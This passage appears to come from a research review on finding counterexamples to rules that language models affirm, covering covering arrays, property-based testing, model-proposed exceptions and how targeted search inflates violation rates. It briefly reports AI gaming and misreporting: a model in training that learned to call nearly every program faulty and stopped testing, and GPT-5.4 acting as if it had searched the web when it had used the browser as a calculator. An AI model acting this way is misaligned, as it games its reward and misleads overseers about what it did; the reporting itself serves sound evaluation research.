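The argument for accepting this risk comes from conventional software, where most failures depend on very few settings. In a NASA database that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, 67% of the failures needed only a single value to trigger them, and 93% needed at most two. Even so, they warn that pairwise testing can miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, states that its method assumes only a small number of factors interact. There is no obvious reason why a language model's exceptions should follow the same pattern.

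Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, checked how well covering arrays do on models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in 20 ways, such as blurring it slightly or heavily, and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors. For each question, they ran all 400 combinations of an image alteration with a question alteration. They then looked at the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original form and after each of the 40 single alterations. This in effect tests the implication that a model which copes with every single alteration also copes with every combination.

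For two Qwen models, fewer than 0.6% of the combinations were violations. But they were spread over many questions, and 26% to 29% of the questions failed under at least one combination. Because Wan and Wang had the complete results, they could calculate how many of these vulnerable questions a smaller set of 25 combinations would have found:

| Choice of 25 combinations | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
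|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46% | 40% | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for all pairs | 51% | 55% | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest alterations first | 61% | 68% | 65% | 68% |
| Those that most often fooled the other three models | 66% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays beat random choice, but a crude guess about where models fail did better than both. Results from other models were the best guide, except perhaps for BLIP-2, where the sample was too small to tell. This suggests using a covering array when nothing is known about where the exceptions are, and otherwise using at least some of the tests on the likely places. The models are small and older, and altered images are very different from rules about tenancies, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

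### Random and exhaustive testing of software

Programmers have long tested implications in this way, such as "if a list is in order, then inserting an element in the right place leaves it in order". *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced a tool that tests such implications on random inputs. The tool discards any input that fails the premise and continues until 100 inputs have satisfied it or, by default, until it has tried 1,000 candidates. If it reaches that limit first, it reports how many tests it completed, for example 64.

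A less obvious problem with discarding inputs is that those left tend to be short. In one run on the property about ordered lists, 49 of the 100 lists that satisfied the premise were empty and 32 had a single element. Every list that short is in order, but only half of two-element lists are, and about one in 120 lists of five different elements. The test passed, but only 19 of the cases had a list with more than one element, and a faulty insertion program could easily work on the other 81. Random tenancy agreements that satisfy the premise "contains no unlawful clause" would likewise tend to be short.

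Claessen and Hughes recommend writing a generator that produces only ordered lists, which is equivalent to fixing the premise in a template. The generator also lets the tester control the length of the lists. When discarding is unavoidable, it helps to report how many inputs were discarded. In an example from Simon Fraser University's *Testing with QuickCheck*, the output shows that 100 tests passed and 16 inputs were discarded.

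A related tool, SmallCheck, tests every input up to a certain size instead of random ones. With three possible elements and a maximum length of four, there are 121 lists, of which 35 are in order. SmallCheck would try each of them and could prove that none is a counterexample, but it wouldn't test lists of length five. Runciman (2008), in *smallcheck 0.2.1*, defends this approach with the folk wisdom that if a program fails at all, it almost always fails in some simple case. Neither tool is always better, and SmallCheck's maintainer, in *QuickCheck vs. SmallCheck* (2018), admits to often preferring QuickCheck for a specific task.

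A template has no natural measure of size, but one can start from an ordinary object and change one slot, then two, and so on. In Blum and colleagues' template, 22 of the 450 sentences differ from a given starting sentence in at most one slot, and 162 differ in at most two. It is doubtful that the simple cases are enough for language models. All the questions in Wan and Wang's analysis had passed every alteration applied alone, but over a quarter of them failed under some combination for the Qwen models.

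Another shortcut, testing partly specified inputs, fails more clearly. Hackage's *lazysmallcheck* describes a version of SmallCheck that does this. If the property holds however the rest of the input is filled in, the program doesn't need to try the completions. For instance, a list that begins with 2, 1 is out of order whatever follows. But a language model's label for a partial description can change when the description is completed. BERT-large gave "He" to lawyers from an unknown place, so a program that treated that label as final would have skipped the Australian lawyers, the only ones who got "She".

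### Adding the wording as a slot

Recent studies vary the wording as well as the objects. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotyped statements. Each question had five equivalent wordings, and for 17.1% of model-statement pairs, the answer differed between wordings.

The wording doesn't explain all of this disagreement, because the models sometimes changed their answer to the same question. On a smaller set of statements, three answers disagreed 10.5% of the time when the wording varied and 6.3% of the time when the question was identical. So a single disagreement doesn't prove that the wording caused it, and repeating a complete pass over a template may give a slightly different list of violations.

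In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer as wrong if it uses a synonym. They tested seven models with 12 templates and found them more robust than earlier work had suggested. This objection probably applies less to Gan and colleagues' result, since their models had to choose between two fixed answers.

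Rewording a prompt can also determine whether the model gives a label. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna rated places on qualities such as the intelligence of the people who live there. Reversing the rating scale raised its refusal rate in one setting from 10% to 61%, although the pattern in the ratings it did give stayed much the same. An enumeration that counted these refusals as "no" would have found many false counterexamples.

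Other studies show that rewording can change the size of an overall tendency without changing its direction. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English was positive for all three wordings but ranged from 0.26 to 0.48. That is reassuring for someone who wants to know the direction of a bias, but less so for someone testing a strict rule, because a change in the score means that some individual answers changed.

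*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) averages over many phrasings so that no single phrasing drives the result. For a counterexample search, keeping the answers separate is better, because an average can hide an object that breaks the rule in only one wording. The phrasings also need checking, since one of the paper's training templates begins "Until the recent update", which suggests that the statement is no longer true.

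Varying the wording multiplies the number of prompts, just as varying any other slot does. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) combined three headers, three sets of instructions, three footers and two layouts into 54 versions of every prompt, which was so many that it could test only three models that way. When there are too many combinations to run, it is better to spread the questions over many templates than to use them all on one. Gan and colleagues compared ways of allocating 200 questions per model to estimate how often the model endorses a stereotype. The average error was 10.6 percentage points with a single template, 1.9 with a random selection from 360 templates, and 1.8 with a carefully balanced selection. The templates also differed in the task and the role assigned to the model, so varying the wording alone would have a smaller effect.

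A covering array can include the wording too. Five wordings of Blum and colleagues' template would make 2,250 fully specified sentences, but 90 are still enough to include every pair of values, so each wording occurs with every period, continent and occupation. Most objects would then not appear, and the rest would each appear in only one wording, so any apparent counterexample would need testing in the other four before it counted.

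## How good are language models at proposing counterexamples?

A language model can name objects that enumeration would miss because they aren't on any list. In the running example, simply asking for mammals that don't bear live young is enough to get counterexamples. For harder rules, reported success rates range from under 9% to over 90%, depending on the model and the subject.

### From proposals to counterexamples

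The search works as follows:

1. Ask a model for objects that satisfy the premise and might fail the conclusion. Repeat the request in new conversations until the lists contain little that is new.
2. Merge duplicates, including different names for the same thing.
3. Label each object with a separate question for every attribute in the premise and the conclusion. The questions should not mention the implication, or that the object is a suspected exception.
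4. Look up the apparent counterexamples in a source that does not depend on the model.

Suppose the model proposes eight mammals that might not bear live young: the platypus, the duck-billed platypus, the short-beaked echidna, the spiny anteater, the red kangaroo, the ground pangolin, *Steropodon* and the "Tasmanian egg-laying shrew". The duck-billed platypus is just the platypus, and "spiny anteater" is an old name for an echidna. The labels rule out the kangaroo and the pangolin, which bear live young. *Steropodon* is an extinct monotreme, so it doesn't count if the domain is living species. The shrew does not exist, but a model that made it up may go on to label it as an egg-laying mammal, so it could survive until somebody looks it up. That leaves two counterexamples from eight proposals. (The 25% says nothing about how often the rule fails, since the request was for exceptions.)

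A request for exceptions presupposes that there are some, so a model's explanation of why its own proposal qualifies is weak evidence. The labels therefore need separate questions. *CodeHacker* (2026), which has language models look for inputs that make faulty programs fail, divides the work similarly. The model supplies only the input, not the output that a correct program would give, because it might make up a wrong one.

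### What a second model adds

A model searching for exceptions to its own rule can miss one by never proposing it, or by proposing it and then labelling it wrongly. The two failures often have the same cause. For example, a model that wrongly classifies the platypus as bearing live young has no reason to propose it as an exception. And if the model accepted the rule because the platypus did not come up, it may not come up in the search either, although explicitly asking for exceptions makes it more likely.

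A second model is more useful for proposing objects than for labelling them. Only one model has to name an exception such as the platypus, and a bad proposal wastes only the effort of checking it, so the two models' lists can be pooled. If each model misses 30% of the exceptions, the pooled list misses 9% when their misses are independent and 30% when they miss the same ones. Labels can't be pooled this way, because a wrong "no" from either model would create a false counterexample. Requiring both models to agree on a label helps only to the extent that their errors differ.

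Under the internal standard, the tested model's own labels determine what counts as a counterexample. The second model should therefore only propose candidates, not label them, because otherwise the search would no longer be about the tested model's labels.

### Counterexamples to definitions

*The Counterexample Game* tested whether models can challenge definitions with counterexamples, as philosophers do. One of the two researchers, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "sandwich" and "to lie". One definition was "A game is an activity done for fun." A model then described a case that the definition would misclassify, another instance of the model revised the definition to handle that case, and the process repeated. In one version, Claude Opus 4.5 did both jobs for ten rounds in each of six separate chains per concept, producing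 1,200 counterexamples.

A definition can fail in two directions. The one above combines "game → done for fun" with "done for fun → game". A stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying the evening refutes the first, because poker is still a game. Somebody sunbathing for fun refutes the second. A search against a single implication has fewer ways to succeed because it can use only one direction. But what counts as a game is more open to dispute than whether an animal lays eggs, so success rates for definitions may underestimate those for plain facts.

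Five people, the two researchers and three graduate students in philosophy, judged 60 of Opus's counterexamples from the early rounds. On average they accepted 32% as valid, while Opus accepted 60% of the same counterexamples. Opus disagreed with 108 of the 300 human judgments, and in 96 of these it had accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. For example, Opus cited developmental psychologists to argue that children's make-believe without fixed rules is a game, but four of the five humans thought it isn't.

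Any two of the humans gave the same verdict on only 57% to 78% of the cases, so some disagreement with Opus is to be expected. But that would not explain why the disagreement ran so strongly in one direction. Opus was evidently too lenient when judging its own proposals.

The proposals also got worse as the chains went on. Opus judged 69% of the counterexamples to the original definitions valid, but only 42% to 50% in the next two rounds and 17% to 30% from the sixth round on. People would presumably accept fewer. If they accepted about half as many as Opus throughout, as they did for the 60 they judged, the rate from the sixth round on would be roughly 9% to 16%.

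In a longer version of the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took random turns for 50 rounds. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95, and the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. This fall probably doesn't just reflect better definitions, because their accuracy, which Opus also rated, stopped rising after the second revision. So a run of bad proposals doesn't show that a claim has no exceptions left.

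Across whole chains, 21% of the mixed group's counterexamples were valid, compared with 36% of Opus's. This is weak evidence against using several models, because the mixed chains were five times as long, their models were weaker, and Opus judged other models' work in the mixed chains but its own work in the Opus chains. The mixed group's models also took turns instead of pooling their proposals. In a pool, a weak model can add bad proposals but can't remove good ones.

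### Exceptions to generics

*Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system for producing exceptions to generics such as "Birds can fly". For that generic, the system collected kinds of bird, built openings such as "Penguins can't", and forced GPT-2 to finish each sentence with a word for flying. Classifiers trained on human judgments then removed sentences that were false or irrelevant. People judged 63% of the system's top-ranked exceptions valid, compared with 52% of those GPT-3 produced when shown three examples and asked for more.

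Those percentages are weak evidence of how well models propose counterexamples in the sense used here, because many of the exceptions would not refute an implication. "Stars produce light" counted as an exception to "Stars produce radiation" because it corrects the impression that stars produce only radiation. All stars do produce radiation, so the strict rule still holds.

Of the 1,385 exceptions, 1,312 came from sentence patterns that name an alternative property, as "light" does here. The other 73 came from the two patterns that deny the property, as "Penguins can't fly" does. On those two patterns, the constrained system had success rates of 30% and 47%, compared with 52% and 59% for GPT-3, although GPT-3's output often didn't follow the required pattern.

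One result from Allaway and colleagues is still useful for choosing candidates. They took kinds of bird, car and so on from both GPT-3 and ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The kinds from GPT-3 led to 4,375 exceptions that passed the classifiers, compared with 1,922 for those from ConceptNet. GPT-3 could suggest narrower groups that a database is unlikely to list, such as young Arctic foxes.

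### Diseases and retrieved evidence

Yang and Lee built the system most like a search for exceptions to elicited implications, for rare diseases that cause ataxia, a loss of coordination. They ran attribute exploration with small language models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters) in place of the expert. For each implication, the program retrieved passages from disease descriptions and had the model consider up to ten candidate diseases. If it could verify one as a counterexample, it added the disease to the table. Otherwise, it accepted the implication.

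In runs that started from ten symptoms, the three models found between 18 and 44 diseases that refuted some implication, but they also accepted many false implications. Yang and Lee compared the accepted implications with expert annotations of 122 diseases. Between 16% and 27% of those they could score were correct, or 15 of 76 in total. For each of the other 61, the annotations contain at least one disease with every symptom in the premise but not every symptom in the conclusion. The search either never considered that disease or got its symptoms wrong.

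Part of the problem was that the descriptions were short and often left out symptoms that the annotations include. The program's retrieval query may have added to it by combining the symptoms in the premise with those in the conclusion. A counterexample lacks at least one symptom in the conclusion, so a text about it should match this query less well than a text about a disease that obeys the rule. Searching for the premise alone would probably find more counterexamples.

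Starting from 20 symptoms gave better results for two of the models, with 42% and 57% of the scored implications correct, but the third, Llama 3.2, stayed at 15%. Its search found only 55 counterexamples, and there were 132 conflicts between accepted implications and diseases already in the table.

In a separate test, Yang and Lee dropped the search and had GPT-4o-mini label every combination of the 122 diseases and 160 symptoms. The 19,520 labels cost 38 cents. Only 22% of the symptoms it ascribed to a disease were in the annotations, yet 91% of the implications derived from the resulting table were correct. Some of these may count as correct only because no annotated disease satisfies their premise. GPT-4o-mini is also a stronger model than the other three. Even so, when a complete list of objects exists and is this short, labelling everything seems a better use of a model than asking it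 for exceptions.

### Faulty programs

The best evidence on how well models find counterexamples comes from computer programs, because a computer can check the answers. The claim that a program is correct is an implication, since it means that if an input is permitted, the program produces the right output. A counterexample is a permitted input for which the program produces a wrong output.

For instance, a program has to choose the most valuable set of items that fits into a bag with a 9 kg limit, and it always takes the item with the highest value per kilogram first. One item weighs 7 kg and is worth $8, and three others weigh 3 kg and are worth $3 each. The program takes the 7 kg item and has no room for anything else, so it ends up with $8, when the three lighter items would have been worth $9.

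REFUTE, a benchmark from 2025, consists of faulty programs like this one. It excludes those that random inputs could break, so the remaining programs fail only on unusual inputs. The best models of the time found failing inputs for fewer than 9% of them.

Newer models do far better on similar collections. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) tested a range of models on 2,125 faulty programs from programming competitions. The model saw the problem and the program, and had to write a short script that prints an input meant to make the program fail. A validator checked that the input was permitted, and a judge compared the faulty program with a correct one on that input. With one attempt per program and without running code, Claude Opus 4.8 broke 76% of the programs and the best model broke 82%.

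About half of those programs (1,046) had passed the standard tests before someone in the competition community found an input that broke them. This half is the closest match to the programs in REFUTE. Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67% of it, and the best model broke 77%. The two collections differ, so the rise from 9% does not measure progress exactly, but the choice of programs cannot explain most of a rise that large.

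An input that passes a check like this is a valid counterexample whether or not the model understood the fault. Three competitive programmers reviewed the explanations one model gave for its inputs. When the explanation was wrong or empty, the input still broke the program about 10% of the time. The same model also found inputs that broke at least two programs that had passed the official tests.

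### Mathematical statements

In mathematics, counterexamples can be checked even more strictly with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. If Lean accepts a proof that some object violates a conjecture, the conjecture as written is false.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained models to produce counterexamples that Lean can verify. There are few ready-made false statements to practise on, so they made their own by damaging true ones. Suppose a proved theorem says that everything with properties H₁ and H₂ also has property C. Dropping H₁ leaves the claim

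H₂ → C,

which is often false, since theorems tend to include their hypotheses for a reason. A counterexample x to the new claim has H₂ and lacks C. It must therefore also lack H₁, because otherwise it would refute the original theorem.

This gives the model an easier goal. During training, a Lean proof of the full counterexample earned 0.8 points and a proof that some object lacks H₁ earned 0.2, so a model could learn from partly successful attempts. About 322,000 theorems yielded 575,000 practice problems. One small model proposed the counterexamples and another wrote the proofs. They solved 49% of held-out problems on the first attempt, compared with 43% when only full counterexamples earned points.

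The trick also works on mammals. "Mammal, has nipples → bears live young" is true of all living species, again considering only females, so any exception to "mammal → bears live young" must be a mammal without nipples. We can therefore look for exceptions by asking a model for mammals without nipples. This question doesn't mention birth, so it could turn up the platypus even if the model is wrong about how platypuses reproduce.

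Li and colleagues then tried their models on 1,058 problems derived from textbooks of counterexamples. The models solved 222 at the first attempt, compared with 127 for the best existing system. With nine attempts at each problem, the totals were 302 and 224. The systems compared were small or are now old. The totals also probably understate how often the systems had a correct idea, because a problem counted as solved only if Lean accepted a proof, and a model may have found the right object but failed to write the proof. Some of the problems had also been garbled in the translation into Lean's language.

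AI systems have also disproved several well-known conjectures. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

Famous successes are a poor guide to how often models succeed, because failures go unreported. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) therefore drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers. They gave each one to GPT-5.6 Sol, then gave the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55. The first attempt produced 49 of the counterexamples and cost about a dollar per conjecture.

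A new instance of the same model reviewed each solution, and 84% passed. No expert checked the solutions, and Jenne and colleagues warn that the solver and the reviewer may make the same mathematical errors. Opus was lenient towards its own counterexamples to definitions, which is a reason to take that warning seriously, although a reviewer has more to check in a mathematical argument than in a judgment about what counts as a game.

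The models classified about 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two attempts as ones that a specialist would routinely try. Trying routine examples also works in other subjects. For instance, someone testing rules about mammals could start with the platypus, bats, whales and the naked mole-rat, which together violate many generalisations.

A significant share of the counterexamples seemed to depend on careless wording. One was the trivial group, a mathematical structure with a single element, and another was a network with a single point, which the model labelled a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who posed the conjectures probably assumed that such cases didn't count. Similarly, a male dog is a counterexample to "every mammal bears live young" only if the statement is taken literally. Lean would not help here, because it checks the statement it receives, not what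 somebody meant by it. The only protection is to state the domain precisely, and even then the counterexamples are worth reading.

### Why the results differ so much

The ability of the model accounts for a good deal. Because every model in Deng and colleagues' study faced the same programs, the effect is easy to see:

| Model | Faulty programs broken |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% |
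| Kimi-K2.5 | 43% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, able to run code | 41% |
| The same, after further training | 63% |

Running code let the smallest model test possible counterexamples before choosing one, which more than doubled its success rate. With both code and training, it came close to GLM-5.2, which is over 20 times larger but could not run code.

The training worked only because it rewarded the model for finding counterexamples. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded the model only for judging correctly whether a program was faulty. Since 85% of the practice programs were faulty, it could score well by calling nearly every program faulty. It almost stopped running tests, and its verdicts on new programs were right only 56% to 58% of the time. In the final version, a correct verdict of "faulty" earned 0.05 points and an input that broke the program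 earned 0.75.

Without tools, the smallest model judged about 65% of programs correctly in a collection where two thirds were faulty, so it would have done just as well by always answering "faulty". Claude Opus 4.8 was right about 95% of the time on the easier programs in that collection and 82% on the harder ones, so a strong model's opinion is some evidence. But a model's answer that a rule has exceptions is much better evidence when it includes an exception that somebody can check.

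Success also depends on the claim. In the experiment with definitions, Opus's counterexamples were valid 55% of the time for "neighbor" and 12% for "mistake", and the differences between concepts were fairly consistent from one chain to the next. If a claim is true, every search fails because there is no counterexample to find.

A failed search for exceptions to an elicited implication doesn't show whether the rule is true or the searcher is weak. The programs in Deng and colleagues' count were all known to be faulty, so every failure there was the model's. Before testing a new rule, a researcher could use the same design by running the search on similar rules with known exceptions. If a model can't find the known exceptions to twenty rules about rare diseases, its failure to find an exception to another such rule is little evidence that the rule is true.

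A poor check can reject good proposals. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) compared several ways of generating tests for faulty programs. Methods with access to a program known to be correct exposed significantly more faults than those in which the model wrote its own solution for comparison. When the model's solution was wrong, it produced wrong expected outputs, and the procedure threw out even simple tests. A real exception is lost in the same way if the model that proposed it then mislabels it.

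Errors in the check matter most when genuine exceptions are rare, as with a random sample. Asking for more proposals doesn't help, because the extra ones go through the same check.

At the other extreme, for some formal problems, an algorithm can find the counterexamples, so no model needs to propose them. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested models on working out a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, from labelled examples. An algorithm can compare two such patterns completely and return strings on which they differ, so it can answer an equivalence query exactly. With these counterexamples and a procedure for repairing wrong guesses, the models' success rate on the hardest problems rose from 3% to 38% in one collection and from 39% to 74% in another.

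Most elicited implications fall in between. A rule about living mammals is relatively close to the programming problems, because a reference work can settle nearly every proposal. For a rule about tenancy disputes, a model may propose dozens of plausible exceptions, but a lawyer would have to decide whether each is a real exception, and two lawyers might disagree.

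## How does targeted search change the apparent violation rate?

A good search makes a rule look worse than it is, because it looks mostly where the rule fails. If somebody reports that a third of the cases they tried broke a rule, we can't tell how often the rule fails in general without knowing how they chose the cases.

### Four numbers for one rule

Consider an invented example. A model affirms that every tenant who has a fixed-term lease and pays the rent on time may stay until the lease ends. The reference distribution contains 100,000 leases that satisfy this premise. Of these, 98,000 are ordinary, and the rule fails for 0.1% of them. The other 2,000 are unusual, say because the home comes with a job, and the rule fails for 40% of them. The violation rate is

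0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.00898,

or about 0.9%. That makes 898 leases, 800 of which are in the unusual group.

A researcher who labels 200 random leases should expect about two violations, but the probability of seeing none is

(1 − 0.00898)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16.

A second researcher suspects that homes tied to a job are a problem, and takes 160 of the 200 leases from that group. The expected hit rate is then

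0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.001 ≈ 0.32,

which means about 64 counterexamples.

So one researcher may report no violations and the other 64, and both would be right. A sample of 200 without violations gives a 95% upper bound of 1.5%, and the true rate is lower than that. The targeted search shows that the rule often fails for a recognisable kind of lease. A random sample of 200 contains only about four leases of that kind, so even if it included two violations, it would be hard to tell what they had in common.

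The 32% hit rate, by contrast, depends mostly on how the search chose leases. If the second researcher had taken half of the leases from the unusual group, the hit rate would have been 20%, and if all of them had come from that group, it would have been 40%. With only 200 unusual leases instead of 2,000, the hit rate would still have been 32%, but the violation rate would have been about 0.18%, a fifth of what it was. Weights can correct for how a search chose its candidates, but the raw hit rate can't be used as the violation rate.

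Two more numbers are useful, and people easily confuse them with the first two:

| Quantity | Question it answers | Leases | "Mammal → bears live young" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | How often does the rule fail where it applies? | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| Hit rate | How productive is this search? | 32% | 100%, when asking for egg-layers |
| Rate in the worst subgroup | How badly does the rule fail for some recognisable group? | 40% | 100%, for monotremes |
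| Number of distinct counterexamples | How many different exceptions are known? | up to 64 | 5 |

An advice service that applies the rule to everyone who writes in needs the violation rate. A tenant whose home comes with a job needs the subgroup rate, because the overall rate of 0.9% would dangerously understate their risk. Someone who wants to repair the rule needs the distinct counterexamples, since one missing condition may explain hundreds of violations. The hit rate is mainly useful for planning. At 32%, finding a counterexample takes about three labels, compared with 111 for random draws.

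### How selection inflates the numbers

Many of the 64 counterexamples may be nearly the same. If 50 of them are leases from one employer with one unusual clause, the search has found one exception 50 times, and a confidence interval that treats them as independent will be far too narrow. Searching near earlier successes makes this worse. It helps to group the counterexamples by why the rule fails and to report the number of groups as well as the total.

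Stopping at the first success also exaggerates the rate, even when the draws are random. Suppose a researcher draws leases at random until one breaks the rule and, if that takes n draws, reports a rate of 1/n. For a true rate p, the average of these reports is

−p ln p / (1 − p),

which for p = 0.00898 is 4.3%, almost five times too high. The reason is that an early hit produces a very large estimate (100% if the first lease is a violation), and late hits can't balance it. Fixing the number of draws in advance avoids this.

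Noisy labels create another problem when the search asks more than once and keeps any failure. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a training method that selects programs whose output a small model mispredicts at least once in four tries. A program that the model predicts correctly 99% of the time is selected with probability

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%,

and one that it predicts correctly 90% of the time with probability 34.4%. This does little harm in training, because running the program supplies the right output. In a counterexample search, it would be a serious mistake. If 1,000 objects all obey a rule and the model labels each correctly 99% of the time, the same filter would produce 39 apparent counterexamples. Asking for one fresh label per hit would remove nearly all of them, though not the errors that a model repeats every time.

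*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a search that rewrites maths questions until a model fails. The researchers also asked the original questions as many times as the search had queried the model. Repetition alone raised the failure rate, though by less than the search did. They then ran each rewording that had made the model fail five more times, and the failure rate stayed high. Without a control for repetition, a model looks worse the more it is queried. In *JevAdvBench* (2026), a full search changed a model's decision on more than three times as many questions as a single try did. Some of these studies count the share of questions that failed at least once, which keeps rising with the number of tries, so the number of tries should be reported with the result.

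The estimated violation rate in the worst subgroup tends to be too high when we use the same data to pick the subgroup and estimate its rate. Suppose a rule fails for 5% of objects in each of 50 subgroups, and we label 20 objects from each. There is a 55% chance that at least one subgroup will show a violation rate of 20% or more. Labelling new objects from that subgroup would bring the estimate back down.

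The same thing happens with whole lists of implications. Suppose 100 implications each have a true violation rate of 0.5%, and researchers check a random sample of 200 relevant objects for each. About 63 of the samples will contain a violation and 37 will not, although the implications are equally good. About two implications will show four or more violations, an apparent rate of at least 2%. A report that mentions only those two makes the implications look at least four times worse than they are. Readers need to know how many implications the researchers tested, and the worst ones need a fresh held-out sample before anyone quotes their rates.

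### Random and targeted tests of the same claims

No published study seems to have tested the same implications from a language model with both a random sample and a targeted search. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of models and from studies of language models' behavior.

Chess gives the cleanest comparison, because the rules settle whether a move is legal. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 small models on nothing but records of chess games. The implication is that if the game so far is legal, the model's next move is legal too. On held-out games, the models trained on the largest collections chose a legal move at least 99.75% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had different opponents play against each model from 1,000 openings, always with legal moves, and counted the games in which the model made an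 illegal one. They needed many openings because most of the opponents were deterministic, so replaying an opening would have repeated the same game. For one of the models, trained on 10 million random games, the results were:

| How the opponent chooses its legal moves | Games with an illegal move by the model |
|---|---|
| The move the model considers most likely | 17.2% |
| The move the model considers least likely | 51.6% |
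| The move that most distorts a readout of the board from the model's internal state | 54.1% |
| At random | 67.3% |
| The move that makes some illegal reply most probable | 97.2% |

Part of the difference from the held-out result comes from counting games instead of moves, since the model has many chances to fail in each game. If 0.25% of its moves were illegal, independently of each other, 17% of games in which it moved 75 times would contain an illegal move. So the 17.2% in the first row is roughly what we would expect from the held-out result, but the 97.2% is much higher.

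The starting positions matter as well. A model trained on 16 million human games appeared much sounder, and the strongest opponent induced an illegal move in only about 39% of games. When each side first made ten random moves, this rose to 66.7%. The human games had presumably taught the model to steer towards familiar positions, where it rarely fails.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) compares random sampling with a guided search for counterexamples. The method builds an automaton to describe which strings a recurrent neural network accepts, and a counterexample is a string on which the two disagree. The guided search uses the network's internal states to look for such strings. For a network trained to recognise balanced parentheses, random sampling found two counterexamples within the 400-second limit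 and the guided search found ten. The resulting automaton agreed with the network on 87% of its training data with random sampling and on 99.98% with the guided search. Random sampling found the first counterexample, "))", faster (0.4 seconds compared with 1.1), but fell behind once only rare disagreements were left.

The ten counterexamples also show why it matters whether one counts refutations or kinds of failure. Nearly all of them were more deeply nested versions of the one before, so they represent few kinds of failure, but each refuted a description that had survived the previous ones.

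A network trained to recognise email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Random sampling found nothing in 400 seconds beyond an example the researchers had supplied. The guided search found seven more counterexamples, including "25.net", which the network accepted as an address.

The rules most like elicited implications come from Anchor, a program that explains a classifier's decisions. For a pit viper in the zoo data, it gave the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins → reptile", meaning that the classifier labels any such animal a reptile. Anchor samples inputs that satisfy the premise and estimates the share that get the same prediction. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) calls this share the rule's precision and defines it under a stated distribution, so the violation rate under that distribution is one minus the precision.

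Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a logic solver to look for any possible input that breaks such a rule. A toad refutes the rule about reptiles, because the classifier labels it an amphibian. The solver refuted 80.5% of Anchor's rules on a dataset about income, 3.0% on one about loans, 99.4% and 84.4% on two about reoffending, and 99.7% on one about credit.

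Those figures are the shares of rules with at least one exception, and they don't measure how often a rule fails. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured that for three of the datasets in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, using small neural networks as the classifiers. Anchor's reported precision averaged more than 0.99. Over all possible combinations of features, precision was lower by 0.13 for loans, 0.34 for income and 0.25 for reoffending, so the violation rate rose from under 1% to between roughly 14% and 35%.

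The count gives every combination of features the same weight, including combinations that hardly anyone has, so it measures the violation rate under a different reference distribution from Anchor's samples. The gaps therefore don't show that Anchor's samples simply missed these violations. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs fairly similar to the one being explained, the gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.20 and 0.21. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) adds that background knowledge rules out some of the counterexamples to such rules, so the solver's results for the five datasets probably include some people who could not exist.

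The best comparison for current language models concerns their conduct. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to predict how often new OpenAI models would misbehave after release. They took a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used a third model to grade the replies. They compared this method with testing on prompts that OpenAI had selected for making earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 and the selected prompts in 7.

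The random conversations also had a modest advantage over the selected prompts in estimating GPT-5.4's rates, giving better estimates for six of nine kinds of misbehaviour, although Williams and colleagues had used data from earlier releases to convert the scores on the selected prompts into realistic rates. Random sampling can still be inaccurate if the test conditions are unrealistic. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, apparently mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment well enough.

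OpenAI states in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 that error rates on a test set of selected prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

### The debate over adversarial test sets

Researchers have argued for years about whether it is fair to compare models on examples chosen to make them fail. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) makes the case in favour. For that study, paid writers produced sentence pairs that a model would misclassify but another person would classify correctly. The writers were not experts but were very good at finding weaknesses. Training on their examples also produced the best results of the time on existing tests, which suggests that the weaknesses were real. Supporters can add that ordinary test sets stop being informative once every model scores highly on them.

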